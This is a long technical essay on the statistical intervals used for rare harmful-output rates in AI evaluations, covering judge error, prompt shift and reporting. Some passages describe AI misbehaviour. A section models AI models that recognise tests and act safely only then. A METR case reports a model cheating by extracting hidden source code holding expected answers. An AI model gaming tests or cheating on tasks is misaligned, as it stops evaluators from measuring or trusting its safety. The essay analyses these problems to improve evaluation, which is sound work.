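| 2 | 628 | 1.8% | 9.3% |
| 3 | 773 | 1.4% | 10.7% |
| 4 | 913 | 1.1% | 11.8% |

If the developer gives up after 1,000 responses, the model passes 11.8% of the time, although each bound on its own has at most a 5% chance of error. If the developer instead planned 1,000 responses and computed the bound only at the end, the model would pass 2.9% of the time. With no limit on the number of responses, the model would always pass eventually, because random variation would push the bound below 1%.

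Many statisticians recommend Bayesian methods for this situation because the posterior does not depend on the stopping rule, and Pilditch relies on this argument. The argument is correct, but the stopping rule can still reduce coverage at a particular true rate. A developer with a flat prior who stops once 95% of the posterior lies below 1% would stop one response earlier than shown in each row of the table, and would wrongly pass the same model about 12% of the time.

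The posterior's guarantee is different and depends on the prior. If the true rates of many models were distributed as the prior assumes, at least 95% of the models that passed would have rates below 1%. But if every model tested had a rate of exactly 1%, about 12% would pass, all of them wrongly.

Pilditch's rule stops sampling when the credible interval is narrow enough, wherever it lies, which removes the temptation to stop on a favorable result. He tested it on three kinds of score at three levels of performance, with about 2,000 planned responses in each of the nine settings. The rule would have saved 57% to 97% of the responses, and its scores differed from those of the full runs by an average of 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is good evidence that the full runs were longer than necessary for measuring capabilities. But the lowest success rate was about 5%, so the main tests never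 triggered his safeguard for rates below 1%, which he checked separately.

A fixed width is also a poor target for rare harm. Pilditch's settings require a 97% interval no wider than 5 percentage points. If his model were simplified to one common rate with a flat prior, sampling would stop after 68 responses if all were harmless, or after 348 with the safeguard's fivefold widening. A model with a true rate of 1 in 1,000 would give 348 harmless responses in a row 71% of the time. The interval would then run from 0 to 1%, which includes the true rate but also includes one in a million.

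### Intervals that allow constant checking

A 95% confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, with at least a 95% chance that *all* of them contain the true rate. The evaluator can therefore check the interval after every response and stop sampling for any reason. Darling and Robbins introduced the idea in 1967.

One construction for independent responses starts with a set of weights $v(q)$ over possible rates, chosen before the data come in and adding up to one. After $r$ harmful responses in $n$, it compares the weighted average likelihood with the likelihood at a candidate rate $p$:

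$$M_n(p) = \frac{\int_0^1 q^r(1-q)^{n-r}\,v(q)\,dq}{p^r(1-p)^{n-r}}$$

If $p$ is the true rate, $M_n(p)$ behaves like a gambler's fortune in a fair game. It starts at 1, and its expected next value always equals its current value. Ville's inequality implies that such a fortune has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The interval at each sample size keeps every rate for which $M_n(p)$ is below 20, so the chance that any of these intervals excludes the true rate is at most 5%.

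| 95% interval | 0 in 1,000 | 6 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Clopper-Pearson, sample size fixed in advance | 0% to 0.37% | 0.22% to 1.30% |
| Confidence sequence, Beta(1, 99) weights | 0% to 0.54% | 0.14% to 1.60% |
| Confidence sequence, flat weights | 0% to 0.99% | 0.06% to 2.17% |

Although the weights resemble a prior, a poor choice only makes the intervals wider, and the 95% guarantee holds whatever the true rate is. An evaluator who expects harm to be rare can therefore use Beta(1, 99) weights to get narrower intervals, which remain valid for people who don't share that expectation. With these weights, the developer who wanted to show a rate below 1% would need at least 473 responses instead of 299, but the chance of wrongly passing a model with a true rate of 1% would stay at or below 5% however long the evaluation ran.

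The construction still assumes independent trials with a common rate, and the 1,000 responses in the 40-by-25 example don't meet that assumption. If the evaluator drew the 40 prompts at random, each prompt can instead count as one trial, and the quantity to estimate becomes the share of prompts that yield harm at least once in 25 responses. Two of the 40 prompts did so. The Clopper-Pearson interval is 0.6% to 16.9%, and the confidence sequence with flat weights gives 0.1% to 24%.

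## Which errors does the interval leave out?

The intervals described so far, including the confidence sequences, account for sampling error and, with a suitable statistical model, for clustering by prompt. They don't account for errors that arise when a judge mislabels responses, when real prompts differ from the test prompts, or when the AI model behaves better because it is being tested.

### When most flags are wrong

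A judge's sensitivity, $s$, is the share of harmful responses that it flags. Its false-positive rate, $f$, is the share of harmless responses that it flags by mistake. At a true harmful-output rate of $\theta$, the judge flags a share

$$p = s\theta + f(1-\theta)$$

If the true rate is 0.1% and the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%, it correctly flags 0.09% of all responses and wrongly flags another 1.00%. The total flagged is about 1.1%, eleven times the true rate, and only 8% of the flagged responses are harmful. This happens even though the judge labels 99% of all responses correctly.

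With 11 flags in 1,000 independent responses, the Clopper-Pearson interval is 0.55% to 1.96%, which excludes the true rate. With 1,089 flags in 100,000, the interval narrows to 1.03% to 1.16%. The flagged share is also a poor measure of missed harm. If the sensitivity were 50% instead of 90%, the share would fall only from 1.09% to 1.05%.

Even a very low false-positive rate can matter when an evaluator looks for a single harmful response among thousands. Angell and colleagues counted a request as yielding harm if their judge scored any of 10,000 responses at 0.75 or more on a scale from 0 to 1. A judge with a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000 would wrongly flag at least one response from a perfectly safe model on 63% of requests. The rate was probably much lower for Olmo-3-7B, since 82% of its requests had no flagged responses. If the rate was the same for every request, it was at most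 about 1 in 50,000. But a judge's error rate may differ between models, and Angell and colleagues list judge error among their limitations.

### Subtracting the false positives

Solving the equation above for the true rate gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for imperfect screening tests:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\hat p - f}{s - f}$$

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives this form for a model's failure rate, assuming the judge flags failures more often than successes.

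The corrected estimate is negative whenever the judge flags fewer responses than false positives alone would produce. If the 6 harmful labels in the 40-by-25 example came from a judge with a 1% false-positive rate, the corrected rate would be −0.45%. At a true rate of 0.1%, about 35% of samples of 1,000 would give a negative estimate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which applied the correction to a classifier of similar review comments, set the estimate to zero whenever the classifier flagged fewer than 3.2% of pairs. Such a zero means that false positives could explain all the flags, which is much weaker than evidence that the true rate is zero.

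The evaluator also has to estimate the judge's error rates. Suppose people confirm that 200 responses are harmless, and the judge flags 2 of them. The estimated false-positive rate is 1%, with a 95% interval of 0.12% to 3.57%, so the evaluator could expect anywhere from 1 to 36 false flags per 1,000 harmless responses. The 11 flags in the example might be almost all correct or all wrong.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, include this uncertainty in the interval. With $m_0$ harmless and $m_1$ harmful responses in the check set, the variance of the corrected rate is about

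$$\frac{1}{(s-f)^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\frac{f(1-f)}{m_0} + \theta^2\frac{s(1-s)}{m_1}\right]$$

Only the term with $n$ shrinks as the judge labels more responses. In the example, the standard error is 0.87 percentage points with 1,000 responses and would still be 0.79 with an unlimited number. Both are at least about eight times the true rate.

The interval is computed by adding a few invented counts to each estimate and cutting off impossible values. Suppose a judge flags 11 of 1,000 responses, and in tests it wrongly flagged 2 of 200 harmless responses and caught 90 of 100 harmful ones. The interval then runs from 0% to 1.8%. An evaluator who skipped the judge, read 200 randomly chosen responses and found no harm would get the same interval from the Clopper-Pearson method.

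Lee and colleagues tested the method in 10,000 simulated evaluations at each of 21 true rates, using a judge with 90% sensitivity and a 30% false-positive rate. They measured correct answers rather than harm, but the mathematics is the same. The corrected interval's coverage stayed close to 95%, while intervals from the raw judge labels almost never contained the true rate. But the lowest nonzero rate tested was 5%, and near zero the corrected interval extends about 16 percentage points on either side before truncation, so it is little help with rare harm despite its good coverage.

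They also worked out when a corrected judge gives a more precise estimate than the human labels used to check it. Their formula implies that even a judge with 99% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate gives a less precise estimate than the human labels alone when the true rate is below about 1%. None of the seven language-model judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a set of human preferences between chatbot answers, was accurate enough to improve on the human labels.

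### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference corrects the judge's average error without estimating its sensitivity and false-positive rate separately. People label a random sample of $m$ responses, which the judge labels too. The evaluator then subtracts the judge's average error on that sample from the share it flagged in the main set:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{PPI}} = \hat p - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(\hat y_j - y_j)$$

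Here $\hat y_j$ is the judge's label and $y_j$ is the human label, and 1 means harmful. PPI++, a refinement, starts from the average human label and adds a multiple of the difference between the judge's flag rates in the two sets. The multiple is set to minimize variance, so a poor judge gets little weight.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that the basic method's large-sample variance is never higher than that of the Rogan-Gladen correction. Putting the example's values into their variance formulas shows how the methods would perform at a true rate of 0.1% with 200 human labels.

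| Method | Standard error, 1,000 judged responses | Standard error, unlimited judged responses | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw judge labels | 0.33 points | 0 | 0.99 points |
| Rogan-Gladen, known sensitivity | 0.87 points | 0.79 points | Small |
| Prediction-powered inference | 0.78 points | 0.71 points | 0 |
| PPI++ with the best multiple | 0.22 points | 0.22 points | 0 |
| Human labels alone | 0.22 points | 0.22 points | 0 |

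The best multiple for 1,000 judged responses is 0.07, because most flags are wrong, so the judge reduces the standard error by only about 3%. In practice the evaluator has to estimate the multiple, and a random sample of 200 contains no harmful responses 82% of the time. For those samples, PPI++ gives an estimate of zero with a standard error of zero, as the normal interval does.

The published tests cover much higher rates. Chen and colleagues simulated true rates from 10% to 90%, judges that were right 60% to 80% of the time, and 20 to 200 human labels among 2,000 responses. All the corrected methods had coverage near the nominal 90%, and the PPI++ intervals were typically 35% to 55% narrower than the basic ones. On three sets of human preferences between chatbots, they labeled a random tenth of the comparisons and repeated this 1,000 times. PPI++ again had close to nominal coverage, with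 intervals 27 to 30 percentage points wide, compared with 76 to 96 points for Rogan-Gladen. These results are good evidence for PPI++ where the outcome is common.

When harm is rare, evaluators may also be tempted to fill the check set with known harmful responses, which biases prediction-powered inference. If half of the 200 human-labeled responses were harmful, the judge in the example would miss 10 of them and wrongly flag 1 of the others. Its average error would be −4.5 percentage points, and the corrected rate would be 5.6% instead of 0.1%. Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan-Gladen correction avoids this bias as long as the judge's error rates are the same in both sets. An evaluator who knows how likely each response was to enter the check set can also remove the bias by weighting.

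Assuming that the judge has the same error rates for every model is a strong assumption when comparing models. Suppose two models both have a true rate of 0.1%, but one discusses dangerous topics at more length before refusing, and the judge wrongly flags 2% of its harmless responses, compared with 1% for the other model. Correcting both with the 1% figure would give an estimate of 1.2% for the model with the longer discussions and 0.1% for the other.

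Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a similar failure in real data, with two judges grading two models' answers to exam questions. He measured judge quality by Youden's J, which is sensitivity minus the false-positive rate. On biology questions, one judge had a J of 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for the other's. In one biology comparison, applying the same correction to both models gave a confidently negative difference when the true difference was positive. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the gap between them. In the two-model example, the J values would be 0.89 and 0.88, which would only partly expose the problem, because when harm is rare, a difference of one percentage point in the false-positive rate matters far more than the small gap in J suggests.

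### Reviewing only what the judge flags

People can remove the false positives by reading every flagged response. At 11 flags per 1,000 responses, this takes little work, and if the reviewers are right, their confirmed count divided by the number of responses estimates $s\theta$. In the 40-by-25 example, they would read six responses and learn whether the worst prompt produced harm five times or the judge made the same mistake five times.

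Reviewing only the flagged responses does not measure how many harmful ones the judge missed. If the judge caught only half of the harmful responses, the confirmed share would be half the true rate, and the flagged responses would not show this. Suppose the 6 harmful responses in the example were the confirmed ones. If responses are treated as independent, the upper end of the 95% interval is 1.30%, but it would rise above 2% if another six harmful responses were hidden among the 994 unflagged ones. A reviewer who read 200 of the unflagged responses at random would have a 26% chance of missing all six. Reducing that chance to 5% would require reading about 390.

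Testing the judge on known harmful responses needs fewer labels. If it catches 90 of 100, the interval for its sensitivity runs from 82% to 95%, and correcting for missed responses would raise a confirmed share of 0.09% to between 0.095% and 0.109%. This range depends on the known examples resembling the harmful responses in the evaluation. Examples found by an earlier judge will tend to be the kind that judges can detect, so testing on them may overstate sensitivity.

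An automated check can miss every defect in a sample. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied a deployed agent, built by their company, that takes food and drink orders over several turns of conversation. The automated pass/fail check flagged none of 100 test conversations, but people who read all of them confirmed 23 distinct defects, such as mishandled order confirmations. With no flags, reviewing only the flagged conversations would have found none of these defects, and the Rogan-Gladen correction has no signal to correct.

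These were mostly quality defects in one product, so the miss rate doesn't apply to harmful outputs. The misses were also partly due to the scoring setup. Zhang and colleagues found that the language-model judge often described such defects in its notes, but none of its scoring categories covered them and the pass-fail check never used its scores. Still, they found that defects visible in a single reply were easier to catch than those that depended on earlier turns, so a judge's measured sensitivity depends on the mix of defects in the check set.

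Repeated grading by the same judge may not reduce errors much. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) reports that most of the judges tested kept their verdicts on a large majority of samples when given new context. They changed their verdicts more often on samples with less common words. An unchanged verdict may be correct, but if it is wrong, averaging more verdicts from the same judge would not remove the error.

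### Prompts that were not in the test

Even with perfect labels, a clean result on one set of prompts does not bound the rate of harmful outputs on another set without an assumption that links the two. Kaur proves this using a hypothetical model that produces harm only on one kind of prompt, which is extremely rare in the test but makes up nearly all of deployment. The test will almost always find no harmful outputs, even though the model will almost always produce them once deployed.

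A linking assumption can restore a bound. Let $w$ be the share of real queries that belong to kinds missing from the test, and $h$ the harmful-output rate on those. If the remaining queries resemble the test prompts, then

$$\theta_{\text{deployment}} = (1-w)\,\theta_{\text{test}} + w h$$

The one-sided 95% bound for 0 harmful responses in 520 is 0.57%. If at most 5% of real queries are of missing kinds, and nothing is known about $h$, the bound for deployment is 5.5%. Almost all of that comes from the missing kinds, so testing more of the same prompts would not bring it below 5%. Alternatively, the evaluator might assume that no kind of prompt is more than ten times as common in deployment as in the test. The deployment rate is then at most ten times the test rate, so its bound is 5.7%.

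Kaur also measured how far AdvBench and HarmBench are from real use by comparing them with 9,089 user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of chatbot conversations. On two measures, one based on word frequencies and the other on embeddings, the average similarity was 0.18 to 0.19 among benchmark prompts and about 0.06 between benchmark prompts and real queries. By two measures of distance between whole distributions, the benchmarks were about as far from each other as from the real queries.

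The benchmarks' low similarity to real queries is unsurprising, since people wrote them to ask for harmful things and most users don't. Kaur limits the conclusion to ordinary traffic. The benchmarks might still resemble the requests of real attackers, but checking that would take a large public collection of real attacks, which Kaur does not believe exists. Similarity of text also doesn't establish similarity of harm rates, because nearly identical prompts can produce harm at very different rates and prompts with few words in common can produce it equally often.

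Angell and colleagues' earlier experiment with 25 ordinary rewrites of each harmful request shows how different those rates can be. With Phi-4, the estimated rate for one request rose from 5 in a trillion to 0.15% for its worst rewrite. Angell and colleagues then drew 100 responses directly from each model for a subset of 100 requests, using both the original wording and the rewrite with the highest estimated rate.

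| Model | Requests with at least one harmful response, original wording | Same requests, worst rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% | 61% |
| Phi-4 | 5% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 64% |

The new responses rule out noise in the earlier estimates as the only reason the worst rewrites looked bad. But the comparison is between one original and the worst of 25, so it shows how much wording can matter, not how much a typical rewording raises the rate. Angell and colleagues describe the rewrites as generally equivalent in meaning, though a few soften the request. In one original, the user admits to wanting to "trick" a shop into a refund, and the rewrite omits this.

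An evaluator can turn some of this hidden error into ordinary sampling error by drawing wordings at random from those users might choose. Differences between wordings then add to the variation between prompts, and a suitable interval widens to account for them. If one person writes all 40 prompts in one style, the interval cannot account for the effect of other styles, however many responses the evaluator collects.

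### Models that recognize a test

A model may also behave differently when it recognizes a test, even if the prompts look like real ones. Suppose it recognizes a share $a$ of the test prompts, always behaves safely on those, and behaves as usual on the rest. The rate of harmful outputs in the test is then $1-a$ times the deployment rate. At 50% recognition, the bound on the deployment rate rises from 0.57% to 1.1%, and at 90% it rises to 5.7%. A model that recognized every test prompt could pass any evaluation. Kaur points out that the same problem weakens evidence from attack campaigns, because teams measure a campaign's success rate on a reference model that may not react to tests as the target does. In the earlier hypothetical campaign, one failure cuts the odds that the target is unsafe ninefold. If an unsafe target recognized half of the campaigns and behaved safely in them, one failure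 would cut those odds only 1.6-fold.

### Showing these errors beside the interval

More responses bring the flagged share closer to its long-run value, but that value is still affected by the judge's mistakes, the choice of prompts and the model's reaction to being tested. Reducing those errors takes more human labels, prompts from other sources, or tests that the model is less likely to recognize as tests.

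Until those data exist, an evaluator can recompute the interval using a range of plausible values for each error. The ranges below are invented for the 40-by-25 example, and the recalculation starts from the interval for these 40 prompts.

| What the calculation allows for | Assumed range | Resulting interval |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling of responses only | None | 0.22% to 1.30% |
| Judge error | Sensitivity 70% to 95%, false positives 0% to 0.5% | 0% to 1.9% |
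| Different prompts in deployment | A tenth to ten times the test rate | 0.02% to 13% |
| Recognition of the test | 0% to 50% of prompts | 0.22% to 2.6% |

Listing the errors in separate rows shows which assumption matters most, here the link to deployment prompts. Taking the worst value of every error at once gives an upper end of about 37%, but that is too pessimistic unless the errors are likely to occur together. If there are data on an error, the evaluator can replace its range with a probability distribution. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) did this for judge error when comparing two test conditions. It used Jeffreys priors for the flag rates, sensitivity and specificity (one minus the false-positive rate), and made 200,000 random draws from their posteriors. With these priors, a judge that missed nothing in a small check set was not treated as perfect. The interval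 for the corrected difference ran from −14.6 to +19.7 percentage points, too wide to show which condition scored higher.

An evaluator who can't defend any range can instead report how large an error would have to be to change the conclusion. *Validating the Comparison* reports how many of 600 labels would have to change to bring each reported difference to zero. The number was 7 for one difference and 50 for another. In the 40-by-25 example, the claim that the deployment rate is below 2% would still hold if the deployment rate were up to 1.5 times the test rate, provided that the labels are correct and the model doesn't react to being tested.

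## How can a reader tell whether an interval reflects the data or the model?

A reader can tell how much of an interval comes from the responses and how much from the statistical model by changing one assumption at a time and seeing how far the endpoints move. Evaluations usually show little of the calculation behind an interval, but some of these checks need only a count and a calculator. Others need the results for each prompt, and the most demanding need a short program.

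### Checks on the published count

The easiest check is to recompute the interval with as few assumptions as possible. When the count is small and the sample large, dividing these numbers by the number of responses gives the ends of the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval:

| Harmful responses | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number for the lower end | 0 | 0.025 | 0.24 | 0.62 | 1.09 | 1.62 | 2.20 |
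| Number for the upper end | 3.69 | 5.57 | 7.22 | 8.77 | 10.24 | 11.67 | 13.06 |

For 6 harmful responses in 1,000, this gives 0.22% to 1.31%, and the exact upper end is 1.30%. If a published interval is much narrower, the extra precision came from something other than the count. It may have a legitimate source, such as importance sampling, or it may come from an assumption that groups resemble one another. An interval that excludes the observed share also needs an explanation. For example, a flat prior on each of the 40 prompts gives an interval of 3.1% to 5.4%, which excludes the observed share of 0.6%.

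A published interval that agrees with the simple one can still be wrong, because both may treat clustered responses as independent.

A reader can next change the prior. With 6 harmful responses in 1,000, switching from the flat prior to Beta(0.1, 9.9) hardly moves the upper end of the interval, but with no harmful responses the same switch lowers it almost fourfold. In general, the prior is worth checking when it adds about as many harmful responses as the evaluator observed.

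A reader can also change the trial unit. With prompts as the unit, the example has 2 in 40, and the interval for the share of prompts that yield harm at least once in 25 responses is 0.6% to 16.9%. This interval also limits the rate per response on new prompts:

- The rate per response cannot be higher than that share, because a prompt with a rate of $\theta$ yields harm at least once in 25 responses with a probability of at least $\theta$.
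- It cannot be lower than one twenty-fifth of that share, because an affected prompt has at least one harmful response in 25.

The rate per response on new prompts is therefore between about 0.02% and 17%, with 95% confidence. This holds for any pattern of clustering, provided the evaluator drew the prompts at random. The range is too wide to be useful by itself, but it gives the reader a baseline, because any much narrower interval for new prompts depends on an assumption about how prompts vary.

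### Checks on the results for each prompt

If the evaluator publishes the count for each prompt, a reader can drop one prompt and recompute the interval. Without the worst prompt, the example has 1 harmful response in 975, and the Clopper-Pearson interval runs from 0.003% to 0.57%, which excludes the full dataset's estimate of 0.6%. Dropping a prompt with no harmful responses instead gives 0.23% to 1.33%, almost the same as before. When removing a single prompt moves the whole interval below the original estimate, the original interval describes that prompt more than the population of prompts.

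Changing the model family takes more work. Replacing the pooled model with the beta-binomial model that Bowyer and colleagues used for clustered questions gives a 95% credible interval of about 0.4% to 7%. Its upper end is more than five times that of the pooled model's interval.

But that model's Gamma(1, 1) prior on the concentration favors strong clustering, with an average $\rho$ of about 0.6. An analyst who thinks clustering is usually weaker might use an exponential prior with a mean of 10, for which the average $\rho$ is about 0.2. Fitting the same model to the same counts with this prior gives an interval of about 0.2% to 4%, and neither prior is unreasonable.

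Comparing each prior with its posterior shows why the choice matters so much:

| Quantity | 95% range before the data | 95% range after the data |
|---|---|---|
| ρ, strong-clustering prior | 0.21 to 0.98 | 0.22 to 0.88 |
| ρ, weaker-clustering prior | 0.03 to 0.80 | 0.05 to 0.75 |
| Overall rate, strong-clustering prior | 2.5% to 97.5% | 0.4% to 7% |
| Overall rate, weaker-clustering prior | 2.5% to 97.5% | 0.2% to 4% |

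The counts greatly narrow the range for the overall rate but barely change the range for $\rho$. This comparison shows that the evaluation measured the rate to some extent, but the estimated strength of clustering came almost entirely from the prior. Any software that fits a Bayesian model can print the ranges before and after fitting, so evaluators have little excuse for omitting them.

### Coverage at the rate that matters

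The most demanding check is to choose plausible true values, simulate many evaluations from them, and count how often the interval contains the true rate. Suppose the true average rate is 0.5% and prompts vary as in the beta-binomial model with a $\rho$ of 0.14. With 40 prompts and 25 responses each, the pooled Clopper-Pearson interval contains 0.5% when 1 to 10 responses are harmful, which happens in about 76% of evaluations. The interval lies entirely below 0.5% in the 12% of evaluations with no harmful responses, and entirely above it in the 12% with 11 or more.

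The clustered credible interval with the Gamma(1, 1) prior also has too little coverage at this rate. In 15% of evaluations, four or more prompts yield harm, and the interval's lower end is above 0.5%. In another 19%, exactly three do, and the lower end is close to 0.5%. By this rough calculation, coverage is between 66% and 85%, and when the interval misses the true rate, it is too high. Under a prior that favors strong clustering, an affected prompt should yield harm in a large share of its responses, so each affected prompt counts as evidence for a high overall rate. In this population, though, many affected prompts yield harm in only one or two of 25 responses.

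Yet this kind of interval had the right coverage in Bowyer and colleagues' simulations. The results are compatible because those simulations averaged coverage over many true rates and many strengths of clustering. If an analyst draws the true values from the same prior that the interval uses, a 95% credible interval has exactly 95% average coverage, because it contains 95% of the posterior probability for every possible dataset. This does not guarantee 95% coverage at any particular rate.

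Suppose 1,000 independent responses each have the same probability of being harmful, and the model puts a flat prior on that probability. The equal-tailed 95% interval, which leaves 2.5% of the posterior on each side, then has a lower end of at least 0.0025%, even if none of the responses is harmful. If the true rate is 0.001%, or one in 100,000, this 95% interval never contains it.

| True rate | Coverage, flat-prior credible interval | Coverage, Clopper-Pearson |
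|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 0% | 99% |
| 0.01% | 90% | 99.5% |
| 0.02% | 82% | 98% |
| 0.1% | 92% | 98% |
| 1% | 96% | 98% |
| Average over all rates from 0 to 100% | 95% | More than 95% |

Rates below 0.0025% make up only 0.0025% of a flat prior, so missing every one of them hardly lowers the intervals' average coverage. When the true rate is 0.001%, the interval lies above it. This failure is less serious for safety claims than it looks, because the interval's upper end is still a cautious limit.

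Bowyer and colleagues tested their flat prior on true success rates drawn from Beta(10, 10), Beta(100, 20) and Beta(20, 100), and on rates fixed at 0.5, 0.8 and 0.95, with 3,000 simulated datasets at each fixed rate. For independent questions, the mismatch between the prior and the true rates made the credible intervals too wide in small samples, but the problem faded quickly as the samples grew. For clustered questions, the intervals from the clustered model stayed close to their nominal coverage.

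These tests are good evidence that a flat prior on the overall rate does little damage at ordinary levels of accuracy, but none of them covers rare harms. Beta(20, 100) puts 95% of its probability between about 11% and 24%. If success means a harmless response, the rate of 0.95 corresponds to harm in one response in 20. The fixed-rate tests with clusters also used concentrations drawn from the same Gamma(1, 1) distribution that the analysis assumed. They therefore don't show how the intervals perform when clustering is weaker than the prior implies, the condition that caused the misses at 0.5%.

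### The intervals for one dataset

The table collects the main 95% intervals for the 40-by-25 example.

| Method | Interval | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, responses pooled | 0.12% to 1.08% | One common rate and a normal curve |
| Wilson, responses pooled | 0.28% to 1.30% | One common rate |
| Clopper-Pearson, responses pooled | 0.22% to 1.30% | One common rate |
| Flat prior on the common rate | 0.28% to 1.30% | One common rate, plus one invented harmful response |
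| Confidence sequence, Beta(1, 99) weights | 0.14% to 1.60% | One common rate, but no fixed sample size |
| Flat prior on each prompt | 3.1% to 5.4% | 40 invented harmful responses |
| Normal, clustered standard error | −0.39% to 1.59% | Enough affected prompts for a normal curve |
| Cluster bootstrap | 0% to 1.7% | New prompts have only the rates observed here |
| Beta-binomial, strong-clustering prior | 0.4% to 7% | Beta-shaped rates, average ρ near 0.6 |
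| Beta-binomial, weaker-clustering prior | 0.2% to 4% | Beta-shaped rates, average ρ near 0.2 |
| Limits from the share of affected prompts | 0.02% to 17% | Prompts drawn at random |
| Clopper-Pearson without the worst prompt | 0.003% to 0.57% | That prompt does not belong in the population |

The intervals don't all estimate the same rate. For these 40 prompts, the pooled Clopper-Pearson interval is adequate, though slightly too wide. For new prompts of the same kind, only the two beta-binomial intervals and the limits from affected prompts allow for prompts worse than any in the sample. Their upper ends are 4%, 7% and 17%, and the differences come entirely from assumptions about how prompts vary.

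### A public case outside harm rates

METR, an organization that tests the abilities of AI models, has published unusually full checks of this kind on its own estimates of models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, measured by how long a person would need. Estimating it is statistically similar to estimating rates of rare harm, because few of the tasks are hard enough to show where the strongest models start to fail.

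METR fits a curve to each model's results on about 230 tasks. The probability of success on a task of length $t$ is

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\ln h - \ln t)}}$$

where $h$ is the time horizon and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Until 3 March 2026, the software also subtracted a penalty proportional to $\beta^2$ when it looked for the best fit. Such a penalty works like a normal prior on $\beta$ centered at zero, so it made every curve a little too shallow. METR (2026) describes this as a mistake in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*. Removing the penalty lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with no change to the data.

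The values fell because a strong model succeeds at most of the tasks, so the curve must be extended to find where its success rate drops to 50%. Suppose the results fix a model's success rate at 80% for one-hour tasks. The curve then reaches 50% at four hours with a slope of 1, and at 5.7 hours with a slope of 0.8. The penalty tended to have the opposite effect for weak models, since most of their results lie on the other side of the 50% point.

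METR then tried other curves and other choices of data. For Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest horizon at the time, reasonable curves gave 50% horizons that differed by a factor of about 1.5. When METR changed the results on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to all successes, the model's estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record had improved. This happened because the curve was no longer flattened by a few failures on easy tasks. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cut the horizon from about 12 hours to 7 hours and 11 minutes, mostly because of five research-engineering tasks on which the model did very well.

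Most of these changes stayed within METR's published intervals, which often extend a factor of two in each direction. METR computes the intervals by resampling families of similar tasks, then tasks within families, then attempts, so they already include much of the uncertainty from the choice of tasks. METR considers this a larger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve, and the results support that view. METR also tested each curve on task families left out of the fit. A version with one common slope for all models predicted best, which suggests that there is too little data to estimate a separate slope for each model.

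More data have also narrowed the intervals. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR (2026) increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number lasting at least eight hours from 14 to 31. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. More data justify a narrower interval better than a stronger prior would, though METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks and estimated the others.

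A scoring decision had a far larger effect than any of the curves. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR computed the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (the standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
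| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

The last estimate is almost seven times the upper end of the first interval. Resampling tasks and attempts could not have revealed this difference, because every resample uses the same scoring rule. Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which widened the interval. METR concluded that none of the three estimates was a robust measurement. Evaluators of harmful outputs face the same problem when a judge has to label borderline responses, and they too can report the result under each defensible rule.

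### What evaluators report

A reader can make these checks only if the evaluator publishes enough to repeat the calculation. Kaur reviewed nine public disclosures about frontier models and found an exact numerator and denominator for only one yes-or-no harm rate. None of the disclosures described the dependence between observations. Kaur calls the review preliminary and leaves the details to a separate paper, so it indicates that these omissions are widespread but not precisely how widespread.

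Kaur also proposes a template with 22 fields, which evaluators complete for each model and category of harm. They report the trial unit, the number of trials and harmful results counted in that unit, the number of responses per prompt, $\rho$, and the effective sample size. They must also report two upper bounds, an exact one from the raw counts and one from a method that models clustering. Other fields cover the smallest difference the evaluation could detect, how often the elicitation method succeeds against safe and unsafe models, and how much the test prompts differ from those in deployment.

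For the 40-by-25 example, an evaluator could fill in the template with responses as the unit, 6 harmful responses in 1,000, 25 responses per prompt, a $\rho$ of about 0.14 and an effective sample size of about 230. The upper bound is 1.30% for the two-sided exact interval. For the two-sided clustered interval, it is 4% or 7%, depending on the prior for the concentration. The template has no fields for that prior, the judge's error rates or the counts by prompt.

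A laboratory already holds the counts needed for the template, but not an elicitation method's success rates, which require tests on reference models. Kaur's claim that the template needs no new data is therefore only partly true. An evaluator who finds the whole template too demanding could still fill in the first few fields, which most of the checks here depend on.

The same percentage can come from very different sample sizes. *ShallowDefend* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests a defense against multi-turn attacks and gives percentages in its main results table. One version of the defended model answered 98.8% of AdvBench requests safely, so 1.2% of its answers were unsafe. That rounded figure could be 1 unsafe answer in 83, with a Clopper-Pearson interval of 0.03% to 6.5%, or 6 in 500, with an interval of 0.44% to 2.6%.

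A large denominator can also be ambiguous. In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI cites a simulation on more than 54,000 internal tasks from Codex, its coding agent, to support the claim that the model is better aligned than its predecessor. Suppose a kind of failure never occurred in 54,000 tasks. If the tasks were independent, the one-sided 95% upper bound on its rate would be about one in 18,000. If they came from 500 software projects and each project either always or never triggered the failure, the bound would be about one in 170. A reader therefore needs to know the number of projects or users as well as the number of tasks.

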